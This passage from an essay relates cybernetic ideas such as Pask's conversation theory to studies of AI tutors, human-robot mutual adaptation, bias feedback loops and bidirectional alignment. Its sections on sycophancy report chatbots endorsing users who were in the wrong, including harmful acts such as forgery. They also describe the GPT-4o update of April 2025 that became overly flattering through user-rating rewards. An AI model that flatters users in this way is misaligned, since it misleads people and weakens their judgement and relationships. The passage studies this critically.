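Students in the adaptive group completed no more problems than the others, but they spent more time on them and had more productive chats with the same chatbot. They also got harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues used an earlier pilot to argue that difficulty alone did not help, but their analysis of it covers only 28 students. As with SAKI, no group received the sequences chosen for other students, so the trial does not show whether adapting to the individual mattered.

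The trial cannot show whether the chatbot helped, because everybody had it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared students who could use AI while studying with students who could not. Those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test, and a smaller advantage remained a week later, but they did not rate their own knowledge any higher. Some of the first gain may be due to cheating, since students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules during that test.

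The help here was for a different task than in the Turkish study, so the two results may not conflict even though they seem opposite. The students in Turkey had problems to solve and a program that would solve them. Someone studying a new subject can ask for an explanation and still have to learn the material.

Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors. Only 10 measured whether people had learned anything, while most of the others judged the quality of the tutor's replies. One study met the reviewers' standard for testing learning after a delay or on new material. They conclude that the tutors do teach under some conditions, which fits the trials above. They also cite a long field study in which access to Khanmigo, the tutor from the online school Khan Academy, did not automatically lead students to have substantial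 tutoring conversations.

### Conversation theory as a checklist

Conversation theory suggests checking whether the tutor in these systems requires a teachback, keeps a lasting model of the learner, shows its own derivation, and changes its own concept, all of which Joan did with Carol.

None of the trials made students explain a topic and its derivation before moving on. In Taipei, students had to solve a problem correctly before continuing, with unlimited attempts. This is a test of agreement. LearnLM came closer because it was instructed to ask questions that led pupils to find their own mistakes. Many pupils disliked this. One tutor described a pupil who had the right answer, was asked why, and replied, "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Nearly half of the supervisors' edits changed the pace to avoid exasperating pupils.

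Unlike Pask's volunteers, these pupils had not agreed in advance to explain themselves, and some wanted only to finish. Those pupils may have understood, but neither they nor the tutor could know that unless they answered the question they were trying to avoid.

In a study by Northcutt and colleagues, human tutors asked students for an explanation at least once in 62 percent of sessions. The figure for AI tutors ranged from 47 percent for a version of GPT-5.5 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers also counted sessions in which the tutor asked at least two questions to check the student's reasoning or strategy. Human tutors did this in 63 percent of sessions. Claude Opus 5 was the only AI tutor to exceed that figure, and several others scored about 10 percent.

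These counts come from rules that search for certain wording, so "Why did you choose B?" counts even if the student gives a poor explanation and the tutor accepts it. AI tutors that seldom showed these habits could still produce gains like those of human tutors. This is some evidence that asking for explanations matters less than Pask thought, but his claim was mainly about memory, and nobody tested these students again.

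Few tutors keep a lasting model of the learner. Adak and colleagues found an explicit learner model in 20 of their 88 studies, and in 14 of those the tutor used it to decide what to do next. The Taipei system kept a learner model for the whole course. LearnLM's prompt contained no information about earlier sessions, so a supervisor who had already helped a girl twice had to add a greeting that acknowledged this.

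A language model can estimate what a student knows from their conversation, but its estimates may be inconsistent. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) compared a widely used model with deep knowledge tracing, an older method that trains a small network on students' records to predict their next answers. The language model's estimates were less stable over time. Extra training, which took nearly 198 hours of heavy computing, did not fix this.

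Even the better learner models would have disappointed Pask. The Taipei estimate measures how well a student is doing and how fast she is improving, but not which topics she can derive from which others. Martin and a student who misread the question could end up with the same three numbers.

Language-model tutors seem to do better at revealing a derivation. A student can ask why an answer is right and get a page of reasons, then ask for another route to the same result. But the model writes those reasons the same way it writes everything else, and they may not describe the computation that produced the answer. People also make up reasons afterwards. Pask's test avoids this problem because it checks whether the derivation works, which a student can do by trying it on a new case, as Joan did with the room that had no lag.

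The GRE students had a button labelled "I disagree with this answer — continue". They used it on 523 of the 21,769 mathematics problems they answered, and on about one in nine of those from GPT-5.4 mini, the worst case. Pask would probably have wanted the conversation to start at that disagreement, but the button let the student go on to the next problem. The researchers did not check whether the student was right.

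Changing the tutor's own concept is the hardest requirement. Joan added the gap to her mesh only after she saw that Carol's derivation worked. A language-model tutor will often say "You're right" when a student objects, but that may only be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whatever the reasons. Telling the difference requires testing the tutor with badly reasoned objections as well as good ones, and the reports of these trials describe no such test.

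### Students who teach the machine

Teachback makes the student the teacher for a few minutes, and some systems keep her in that role. In Betty's Brain, which researchers at Vanderbilt University developed before language models, students teach a cartoon character called Betty by drawing a map of causes and effects. Betty answers questions by following only the links the student has drawn. If a link is the wrong way round, Betty gets the question wrong, and the student has to find out why. The map resembles Pask's entailment mesh but is simpler.

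In Ruffle&Riley, a more recent system, a student explains a text to one language-model character, Ruffle, while another, Riley, helps as a professor. Adak and colleagues report that it increased students' engagement but gave no significant short-term advantage over reading. This is disappointing for anyone who expects explaining to beat reading, but the test was again an early one, and Pask would have expected the difference to show later.

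A language model is also an awkward pupil because it has usually met the subject in training and has to act as if it had not. Adak and colleagues list ways simulated students go wrong, including fake confusion and leaks of knowledge the student is not supposed to have. Suppose Martin wrongly teaches such a pupil that the room overshoots because the boiler is too powerful. If the pupil then correctly explains what happens with a weaker boiler, Martin will think he taught it well, whereas Betty would have repeated his mistake. The model is more fun to talk to than Betty, but its success is worse evidence about his explanation.

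A language model acting as the learner could be useful if it built its answers only from the student's own statements. The developer could also have it point out the first step that does not follow. That would make it more like Betty, but better at conversation.

### What changes in the tutor

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to a text. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the tutor. At each turn, the system gives the model the conversation so far, known as the context, and the model computes the next words from it. If Carol types in her derivation of the gap, it becomes part of the context and can affect every later reply in that conversation. A new conversation won't include the derivation unless the system has saved a note about it and adds that note to the new context.

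In von Foerster's notation, the weights fix the rules f and g, and the context is the internal state z. Whether the tutor has adapted depends on where the observer draws the tutor's boundary. If the tutor is only the weights, it has not changed, but if it also includes the context, its way of responding has changed for as long as the conversation lasts.

One can argue from Pask's distinction between m-individuals and p-individuals that this is enough for a conversation in his sense. The weights and the computer they run on are the m-individual, which Pask did not require to change. He required a p-individual, a coherent set of concepts that could explain and derive topics, and a model may be able to build one in its context. His prediction about memory also applied only within the same conversation. Pangaro's condition is easier to meet, since it requires only one participant to change, and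 that can be the student.

The first argument against counting the tutor as a participant concerns memory, which for Pask meant rebuilding a concept. After the conversation, nothing in the weights would let the tutor rebuild what Carol taught it. A saved note reading "some thermostats have a gap" is a stored description, which Pask did not count as a concept, although a model that could derive the oscillation from the note would have a better claim to having one. Scott also requires a participant to construct meanings from the messages it receives, and people disagree about whether a language model does that.

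The effects of changes in the context can also fade before the conversation ends. Adak and colleagues cite a study in which language-model tutors of Spanish were told to stay at a learner's level but drifted away from it over long exchanges. They also cite a test in which models changed their teaching only slightly when given information about a student's errors.

For a strict conversation, which has agreed topics and a definite end, adaptation within the context seems to be enough in principle. It is not enough to produce a lasting change like Joan's, who now looks first at the thermostat in every house she visits. A language-model tutor may receive the same good correction from a thousand students and still start the next lesson as it started the first. The company may train a later model on saved conversations, but then the company decides which corrections to keep.

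Carol could test what her tutor has kept. On Sunday, Martin would ask it from his own account why a room swings between 19 and 21 degrees. Carol would teach it the gap on Monday, and Martin would ask the same question again on Tuesday. His Sunday question would show whether the tutor already mentioned the gap before she taught it.

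## Experiments in which people and AI systems adapt to each other

People expect a tutor to change its student, but few expect a chatbot or a joystick to change them, so researchers outside teaching first have to find out whether it does. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as a process in which at least two parties change their behaviour or mental models at the same time "while collaborating with each other". This is nearly the same as mutual adaptation, but it excludes the gunner and the pilot, who respond to each other without collaborating.

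### A robot that estimates who will give way

Robotics researchers were studying how people and machines adapt to each other well before chatbots became common. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review, lists an experiment from 2005. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) built on a model that Nikolaidis, Hsu and others published in 2016. The model's standard example is a person and a robot carrying a table. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), they can turn the table clockwise or anticlockwise, and if they push in opposite directions with equal force, it does not move.

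In the model, a person whose plan differs from the robot's switches to the robot's plan with probability α and otherwise keeps her own. Nikolaidis and his colleagues call α her adaptability. They assume she reacts only to the robot's last few moves, because she has little time to think.

The robot does not know α, so it can try its own plan and update its estimate from her reaction. In this invented example, it starts by treating five values of α as equally likely, and the person refuses to switch three times in a row:

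| Refusals so far | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Chance she switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| 3 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 12% |

If she had switched at the first disagreement, the robot would have ruled out α = 0 and estimated a 75 percent chance that she would switch at the next one.

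Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues used the model in a robot arm that people steered with a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. Each of the 51 participants chose which bottle to take first, and the experimenters then set the robot to favour the other one. The robot scored 11 points for its own bottle and 10 for the participant's, and lost 0.32 points for each step of open disagreement. The extra point offset about three steps of disagreement. If the robot predicted a longer dispute, it would score higher by taking the participant's bottle.

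Other participants used either an obedient robot, which always helped them reach the bottle they wanted, or one that always went for its own. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people were steering towards the robot's bottle by the last of three attempts. With the obedient robot, only 2 of 17 ever changed bottles. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that always went for its own bottle, and about as much as the obedient one, though a study with groups this small could easily miss a modest difference.

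This is direct evidence of change on both sides, since the robot changed its estimates and movements and most people changed their choice at least once. The claim that the team performed better is weaker, because the bottles stood in symmetrical positions and the experimenters decided which one was "optimal" only after the participant had picked the other. They told participants that the robot had "a mind of its own", but not why its bottle was better. The rise in the team's score therefore measures only how many people gave way. Giving way would be useful if one bottle really were too heavy for the robot's arm.

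The robot arm never reconsidered which bottle was better, either. When it yielded, it was because its designers wanted to keep the person's trust, not because she might be right. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) describes learning in a team as two alternating stages, in which partners adapt to each other and the task, then sustain what worked by communicating about it. The paper's study of a person and a virtual robot in a simulated rescue looked only at adaptation. The robot arm and its users likewise adapted without any way to discuss it.

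### Co-Alignment and its simulated person

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) object that this treats human thinking as fixed. They propose Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment, in which people and the model both learn.

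In the main task, MapTalk, an AI has to reach a goal on an 8 by 8 grid with obstacles. It sees only the 3 by 3 area around it. Its partner has the whole map and guides it with short messages, such as a compass direction or a number from 1 to 4. The AI can send back requests and proposals. The pair gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, 5 for each collision and a little for each word. An attempt ends after 80 steps at most.

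The partner is also a program, which Li and Song call a human surrogate. It keeps a table of which message to send in each situation. When the AI sends it a message, the surrogate has a 10 percent chance of revising the table. It also gets about 5 percent of its words wrong, to imitate human mistakes.

Li and Song trained both programs together on the same reward. They also wanted to stop either one from drifting too far from the way it behaved at the start, so they gave each a budget for change:

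total loss = task loss
+ λ₁ × (the AI's change beyond its budget)
+ λ₂ × (the partner's change beyond its budget)
+ other terms

Training lowers the total loss, so a program that exceeds its budget has to gain enough on the task to offset the penalty. Li and Song measured change by KL divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that in some situation the partner at first sends "north" and "east" equally often. Moving to 70 and 30 percent is a change of about 0.08, and moving to 90 and 10 percent is about 0.37. With a budget of 0.2, the smaller change adds no penalty and the larger one adds λ₂ × 0.17 to the loss. Each λ rises while its program is over budget and falls while it is under.

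The other terms favour simple messages, bring the two programs' internal representations closer together, and discourage help from an "instructor", another program that can give guidance.

Li and Song compared this system with a baseline in which only the AI adapted:

| | Both adapt | Only the AI adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reached the goal | 85.5% | 70.3% |
| Average number of steps | 53.8 | 59.7 |
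| "Mutual adaptation rate" | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| "Protocol convergence" | 84.3% | 19.5% |

The results in the bottom two rows follow partly from the design, because the baseline's simulated human could not change. The success rates are more informative, but the baseline also lacked the instructor, the learned message code and the component that links the two programs' representations. Its lower score might be due to the missing instructor and have little to do with one-sided adaptation.

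Li and Song also tested 15 variants of the full system to find out which features mattered, with changes such as a larger network or free help from the instructor. These variants reached the goal in only 3 to 16 percent of attempts, compared with 85.5 percent for the full system, and most attempts ran nearly to the 80-step limit. Li and Song do not explain why small changes should lower the success rate so much. They say that they ran each variant 500 times, in five sets of 100, but every one of the main success rates is a multiple of 1/32, which 32 attempts would produce and 500 could not. Someone else needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the 85.5 percent figure.

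Even a flawless result with a simulated partner would show only that the training method converges, meaning that two programs settle on a code that works for them, not that people would do the same. The simulated partner revises its table one time in ten because Li and Song chose that rate, and it does not simulate boredom or refusal. Since both programs learn from the same reward, their goals cannot conflict. Li and Song acknowledge that they still have to test human participants and interactions longer than 80 steps.

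In their other task, the user explores a set of images. The AI lays the images out on a flat map and suggests where to look, and the user clicks on points. Over ten sessions of 100 interactions, the system's predictions of the user's preferences correlated at 0.59 with the actual preferences. The experiment had no one-sided version for comparison, and the users were again simulated.

### Sad faces and moving dots

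Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested 1,401 people across a series of experiments. In one, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

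The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were unreliable. In the extreme case where the answers have nothing to do with the faces and 53 percent of them are "sad", guessing "sad" every time is right most often. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers with this slight tilt toward "sad", it called every set of faces sad. When they trained it on correct answers with the same tilt, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

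Fifty new people then judged sets of faces, saw the network's answer for each set, and could change their own. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. While working with it, they did so 56.3 percent of the time, rising to 61 percent in the last block. These percentages are based on the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so the participants had learned its bias and were not copying it.

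Further groups of 50 saw answers from other people, or saw answers with a false label:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | Network | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points | 11% |

The rise in the bottom row could easily be chance. The label strongly affected whether people gave way in a particular disagreement. What they learned over time also depended on the answers, which were more biased when they came from the network.

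In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates rose by about 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although by the study's measures the two had influenced them equally.

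Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 percent of the images showed white men. Before and after viewing these images, one group of participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32 percent of the time before and 38 percent after. A group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

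Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect" in which small errors grow into large ones as people and AI systems influence each other. Their experiments support each half of this loop separately. They trained a network on one group's answers, and using that network then changed the answers of a second group. The network stayed the same while the second group used it, and no new network was trained on that group's answers.

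A human bias of 3 points became a bias of 15 in the network, about five times as large. The network then gave new participants a bias of about 6, two-fifths as large as its own. The product of these two ratios is roughly 2, so if both stayed the same, the bias would double each round until it hit a limit. If people absorbed only a tenth of the network's bias, the product would be a half and the bias would die away. Ashby's two needles drifted apart in the same way when the product of their settings was greater than 1.

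Each ratio comes from a single pass, and either could change over repeated passes. People who judged the faces alone lost most of their initial bias after the first block, which works against the bias compounding. Glickman and Sharot also did not establish how long the learned bias lasts.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models are sycophantic when people ask for personal advice and how this sycophancy affects those people.

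Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models that were in public use, including GPT-4o. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51 percent of the time. The human endorsement rate for these posts is zero only because they were chosen for that verdict, and a Reddit crowd can be too harsh. But the models also endorsed 47 percent of a collection of statements about harmful acts, including forging a supervisor's signature.

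The study's best-known result is that AI models affirm users 49 percent more often than people do. This figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the forum was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39 percent of the time, and the gap was 48 percentage points.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each percentage below compares the people who got sycophantic replies with those who did not:

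| Experiment | People | How far they felt in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects are smallest in the most realistic experiment, at about 1 point and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. They are still notable for a single conversation about something the participant had experienced and the chatbot had not. The experimenters randomly assigned people to the two kinds of reply, so the replies caused the difference.

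It is less clear which kind of reply caused the difference between the groups. It may be partly that critical replies made participants more willing to apologise and partly that the other replies made them less willing. The experiments also recorded people's intentions soon after the conversation, but did not check whether they had apologised to the friend or the sister a week later.

For these results, Cheng and colleagues found that a reply had much the same effect whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. Glickman and Sharot found that labels did matter. The different tasks may explain the different findings, since people might trust a computer more than themselves to average 12 faces, but not to judge who should apologise.

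In Pask's terms, a sycophantic chatbot reaches agreement with the user without asking how they derived their view. It may also leave the other party out of the discussion. The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues) reports that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

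According to the preprint, people rated replies that took their side about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Companies use ratings to train models, so if users prefer such replies and training follows their preferences, the next model will take their side more often. The experiments did not test this effect of training, because the models stayed the same throughout.

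### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company explained soon afterwards that it had changed the training in several ways at once, including adding a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

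OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and so had a trial with a small share of users. Some staff who tried the model felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

The episode resembles Ashby's example in which changing a system's sensor changed its goal. OpenAI used the buttons to measure how helpful the replies were, but flattery also influenced how users pressed them. The good trial results fit this explanation, since users who enjoyed the flattery had no reason to complain.

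The episode was more realistic than an experiment but less controlled. It involved one of the most widely used AI products in the world, and the ratings came from real users with problems of their own. But OpenAI investigated its own mistake, and because it had made several changes together, it could not isolate the effect of the ratings. It also published no comparison of how people who got the new model and people who kept the old one behaved afterwards. The account is good evidence that user ratings can help push a model towards sycophancy, but it provides little evidence of how the sycophantic model affected its users.

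Cheng and colleagues mention widely publicised cases that link sycophancy to delusions, self-harm and suicide. These cases justify investigation, but nobody can tell from a single case how the person would have fared without the chatbot. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an article on mental health, cites the experiments by Cheng and colleagues to support treating sycophancy as a psychosocial safety concern "rather than a technical alignment problem". The GPT-4o episode suggests that it is both, since a change to the training signals produced the behaviour and reversing the update removed it.

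### Do people and AI do better together?

Li and Song conclude that mutual adaptation improves what a pair can do. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that people and robots performed better in several settings, including social navigation, when they adapted to each other than when only the robot adapted. But Tong's *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, reports that teams of people and AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgement tasks. They tend to do better at creating content and formulating problems.

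Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Suppose a loan officer is right 70 percent of the time when she predicts whether a customer will repay, and a program is right 90 percent of the time. She accepts the program's answer in four cases out of five and uses her own judgement in the fifth, without knowing which of them is more likely to be right. Together they are right 86 percent of the time, which is 16 points better than she does alone but 4 points worse than the program does alone. To beat the program, she would have to overrule it mainly when it was wrong.

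In the experiment with the bottles, the adaptive robot and its users scored higher than the obedient robot and its users, but the robot that ignored people scored highest. Li and Song do not say how either of their programs would have performed alone. Their composite score includes a comparison with the better partner, but they do not report that comparison separately.

In a real kitchen, if the robot's bottle was the right one, a robot that ignored people would save time but lose some of their trust. If the bottle was wrong, the adaptive version would have led more than half of its users to it by their last attempt. A high performance score could not reveal the mistake, because the robot's designers wrote the scoring. In the dot experiment, Glickman and Sharot knew the true answer, so they could see that adapting to an accurate algorithm helped people while adapting to a biased one misled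 them. Advice about a quarrel can seldom be checked this way, and a company that measured joint success by user satisfaction would have rated the sycophantic chatbot as the better partner.

In a review, Tong argues that teams fail when people trust an AI too much or too little and gradually lose their own skills. Tong argues that explanations from the AI would help the two sides adapt, which would give them a shared picture of the task and of each other. This sequence is plausible and close to what happened between Joan and Carol, but Tong pieced it together from separate studies and did not test it.

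Tong also recounts an objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wants designers to stop portraying AI as a teammate. Shneiderman recommends powerful, highly automated tools that people still closely control. A digital camera, for example, adjusts to the light but lets the photographer decide on the picture. By that standard, a robot arm should take the bottle its user chose, perhaps after warning her that it is the heavy one.

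## Which cybernetic ideas reappear in bidirectional alignment

The main statement of bidirectional alignment is *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a research review by Hua Shen and a large team. They argue that researchers have focused on fitting AI to people and neglected how people adapt to AI. Von Foerster and Pask made similar points about observers and learners decades earlier, but the review cites neither.

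### A review of 411 papers

Shen and colleagues found 34,213 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024 at the main conferences on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. They used keywords such as "alignment", "trust" and "feedback" to narrow these to 2,136, then kept the 411 that could help answer one of six questions about human values and AI.

One person annotated all 411 papers, and twelve others shared a second reading. The team built its framework from these notes, and then two people coded each paper against it. They agreed 78 percent of the time, so different readers can apply the categories fairly consistently, but another team might not have come up with the same ones.

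The framework has two directions. Aligning AI to humans means finding out what people value and building it into systems, for example through ratings, written principles or training data. Aligning humans to AI means helping people understand, criticise and work with AI, and studying how societies change in response. The review also includes auditing AI systems, regulating them and deciding when not to use them, so aligning humans to AI does not mean obeying it.

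Shen and colleagues found gaps in both directions. Most studies asked people directly for their opinions. Few inferred values from behaviour, such as which suggestions a user throws away, or let people adjust a system while using it. On the human side, researchers had done little to teach general skills for using and questioning AI, and most assumed the AI was a less capable assistant. They had also paid little attention to long-term change.

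A later edition, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), appeared as a position paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It identifies three gaps: the design of long-term interaction, the modelling of human values, and mutual understanding. Some of the same researchers, at a 2025 conference on human-computer interaction, criticised most alignment research for treating the process as static and one-way (*Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025).

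### The observer inside the system

Shen and colleagues point out that using AI changes how people think and behave, which in turn changes the values they bring to it. They cite an experiment in which help from an AI changed how people wrote and how they saw their writing. The user is therefore a participant in von Foerster's sense. But their framework presents evaluation mainly as a set of methods, with little about how evaluators affect what they find.

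Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), comes closer to von Foerster. Johnson argues that a benchmark, meaning a standard test for AI models, helps shape what a model appears to be. In May 2022, Google's LaMDA model gave different answers to a question about family depending on whether the wording was "important", "not important" or "unimportant". A researcher who tried only one wording would have reported the effect of her own word choice as a property of the model.

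Johnson's remedy is to ask each question in several ways, average the results, and compare the spread of answers with the spread of people's answers in an international survey. This is easier with a model than with a person, because a researcher can put each wording to the same model in a new conversation, whereas a person would remember the earlier question.

These experiments support the milder reading of von Foerster, in which observers choose the questions and the world constrains the answers. Johnson goes further and argues that the model has no fixed answer for a prompt to reveal. That may be true of a model's "values", but it is less plausible for abilities such as multiplying two numbers, where most sensible wordings of the question should give the same result.

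### Each side's model of the other

Pask's notation represents both what A thinks about a problem and what A thinks B's view of it is. Shen and colleagues divide this modelling of the other party between their two directions of alignment. They list "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, as a way for AI to infer human values. They treat the person's model of the AI as part of deciding how far to trust it.

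The review does not compare the two models. It cites a 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues on mutual theory of mind between students and a virtual teaching assistant, but only as an example of statistical analysis.

Li and Song supply something more exact. Their measure of mutual predictability trains one program to predict the AI's behaviour and another to predict its partner's:

mutual predictability = 1 − ½ × (error in predicting the AI + error in predicting the partner)

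Each error is a proportion of the error from blind guessing. Suppose each side has four possible actions, so a guess gives each action a 25 percent chance. If the first program gives a 70 percent chance to whatever the AI does, its error is about 0.26. If the second gives a 50 percent chance to whatever the partner does, its error is 0.5. Mutual predictability is then 0.62, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

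The measure does not ask for reasons. Joan and Carol could have predicted each other's graphs perfectly while disagreeing about the cause.

### Tests of understanding and visible reasoning

The 2025 edition names mutual understanding as a gap, but the evaluation methods in the 2024 review do not test it directly. They cover team performance, the user's workload, satisfaction and trust, records of the user's actions, and surveys and interviews. A person and an AI could do well on all of these while misunderstanding each other.

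The closest thing to a test is an earlier experiment by Shen and Huang, which the review cites. People saw explanations of a model's behaviour and had to guess which wrong label it had given. Explanations that developers considered effective did not help. Like Joan's question about the room with no lag, the task required people to work out something they had not been told, but it tested only whether they understood the model.

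The review also cites a paper by Ma, Shen and colleagues that uses a language model as a "teachable agent" to help students learn to debug programs. This puts the student in the teacher's role, as teachback does, but the review lists the paper under AI tutors and does not suggest using the method to check understanding between people and AI in general.

Pask's requirement that learners externalise their reasoning has a closer counterpart in the interfaces Shen and colleagues propose, which let people ask an AI for a step-by-step justification. The roles are reversed, because in CASTE the student showed her reasoning and the computer checked it.

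This reversal matters because Pask's checker had an expert's mesh to check against. Shen and colleagues also want people to validate work that is beyond their abilities, but a person doing so may not notice a faulty step. They suggest that groups could check answers together using verification tools.

An AI might also give a false justification. Shen and colleagues recommend comparing what an AI says with the activity inside its network, as a polygraph compares a person's answers with signs such as pulse. The polygraph is a poor analogy, since psychologists widely doubt that polygraphs can detect lies. Pask's learners had agreed to cooperate, so he did not need to check whether they were lying.

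### Novelty and choice

Musicolour stopped responding to a pianist who repeated herself. The review treats novelty as something people value, under the heading "stimulation". Of the three values listed there, the team found papers on a varied life but none on an exciting life or daring. The review also cites Shin and colleagues' finding that superhuman AI can improve people's decisions by making them more novel. These passages do not give a rule for when a machine should stop rewarding repetition.

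A much closer match comes from outside alignment research. A program that recommends films has to balance showing what has worked before against trying something else. One well-known rule gives each option a score and picks the highest:

score = average result so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of choices so far and n is the number of times the program has chosen this option. After 100 choices, the second term adds about 0.4 for an option chosen 50 times and 1.4 for one chosen five times. Musicolour's filters likewise added a figure of merit to the time since a setting's last use.

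The film program tries unfamiliar options to find the best one, and it returns to the poor ones less often as it learns. Musicolour kept returning to every setting because Pask wanted to hold the pianist's interest. A sycophantic chatbot is even less like Musicolour, since it may respond to the same complaint with the same sympathy every time.

Von Foerster's imperative to increase the number of choices has the loosest counterpart. The review's list of 69 human values includes freedom, independence and choosing one's own goals. But these are preferences for an AI to match, whereas von Foerster's imperative applies to the person acting, whatever anyone else prefers. If a user cares more about obedience than independence, an AI aligned with her might offer her fewer choices.

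One approach to interface design based on the imperative distinguishes options, which are anything possible, from choices, which are feasible and suit the user at that moment. Under this definition, a new brand of toothpaste would seldom count as a choice, but the designer still has to judge what suits the user.

| Cybernetic idea | Closest modern counterpart | Likeness | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
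| Observer inside the system | Testing how a benchmark's wording affects the result | Close | The alignment review applies the idea mostly to users |
| Each side models the other | Theory of mind, mutual predictability | Partial | Predictions do not have to come with reasons |
| Test of shared understanding | Guessing a model's mistakes from explanations | Weak | Only the person takes the test |
| Novelty to keep a partner engaged | Rules that favour less-tried options | Close in mechanism | The aim is to find the best option |
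| Externalised reasoning | Step-by-step justifications from the AI | Close | The AI explains, and the person may be unable to check |
| Duty to widen choices | Freedom and independence as values | Loose | A preference to match, not a duty |

### Who cites the cyberneticians?

The review's 243 references include one work by a founder of cybernetics, Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*, and none by Ashby, von Foerster or Pask. Alignment researchers know Wiener's article for its warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. The warning is about fitting AI to people, the direction that Shen and colleagues think has had too much of the attention.

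The omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search covered only papers since 2019 and the team added older works by hand. Li and Song trace their ideas to research on joint action, theory of mind and intelligent tutoring, and name no cyberneticians when discussing related work.

Tong begins the history of human-AI collaboration with the American computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart. In 1960, Licklider called for "very close coupling" between people and computers, though he left people to set the goals. Two years later, Engelbart proposed developing tools together with the language, methods and training of the people who used them. His proposal also leads to the idea that both people and machines must change.

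This ancestry is not entirely separate from cybernetics, since Licklider spoke at a Macy conference in 1950. Ideas can also spread through people and textbooks without being cited. Still, the overlap most likely arose because researchers facing similar problems arrived at similar ideas.

A smaller group of writers draws on cybernetics openly, as Koering did with von Foerster's warning about trivial machines. Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, name Wiener and Pask among the pioneers whose work exposes gaps in current research. They find an earlier proposal for mutual learning between people and AI too coarse to guide design. Their framework extends conversation theory to knowledge that people and AI build together, adapts Pask's entailment meshes, and includes two feedback loops that they relate to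 second-order cybernetics. It shows that Pask's work can still inspire a design, but it is a conceptual proposal and does not show that the design works.

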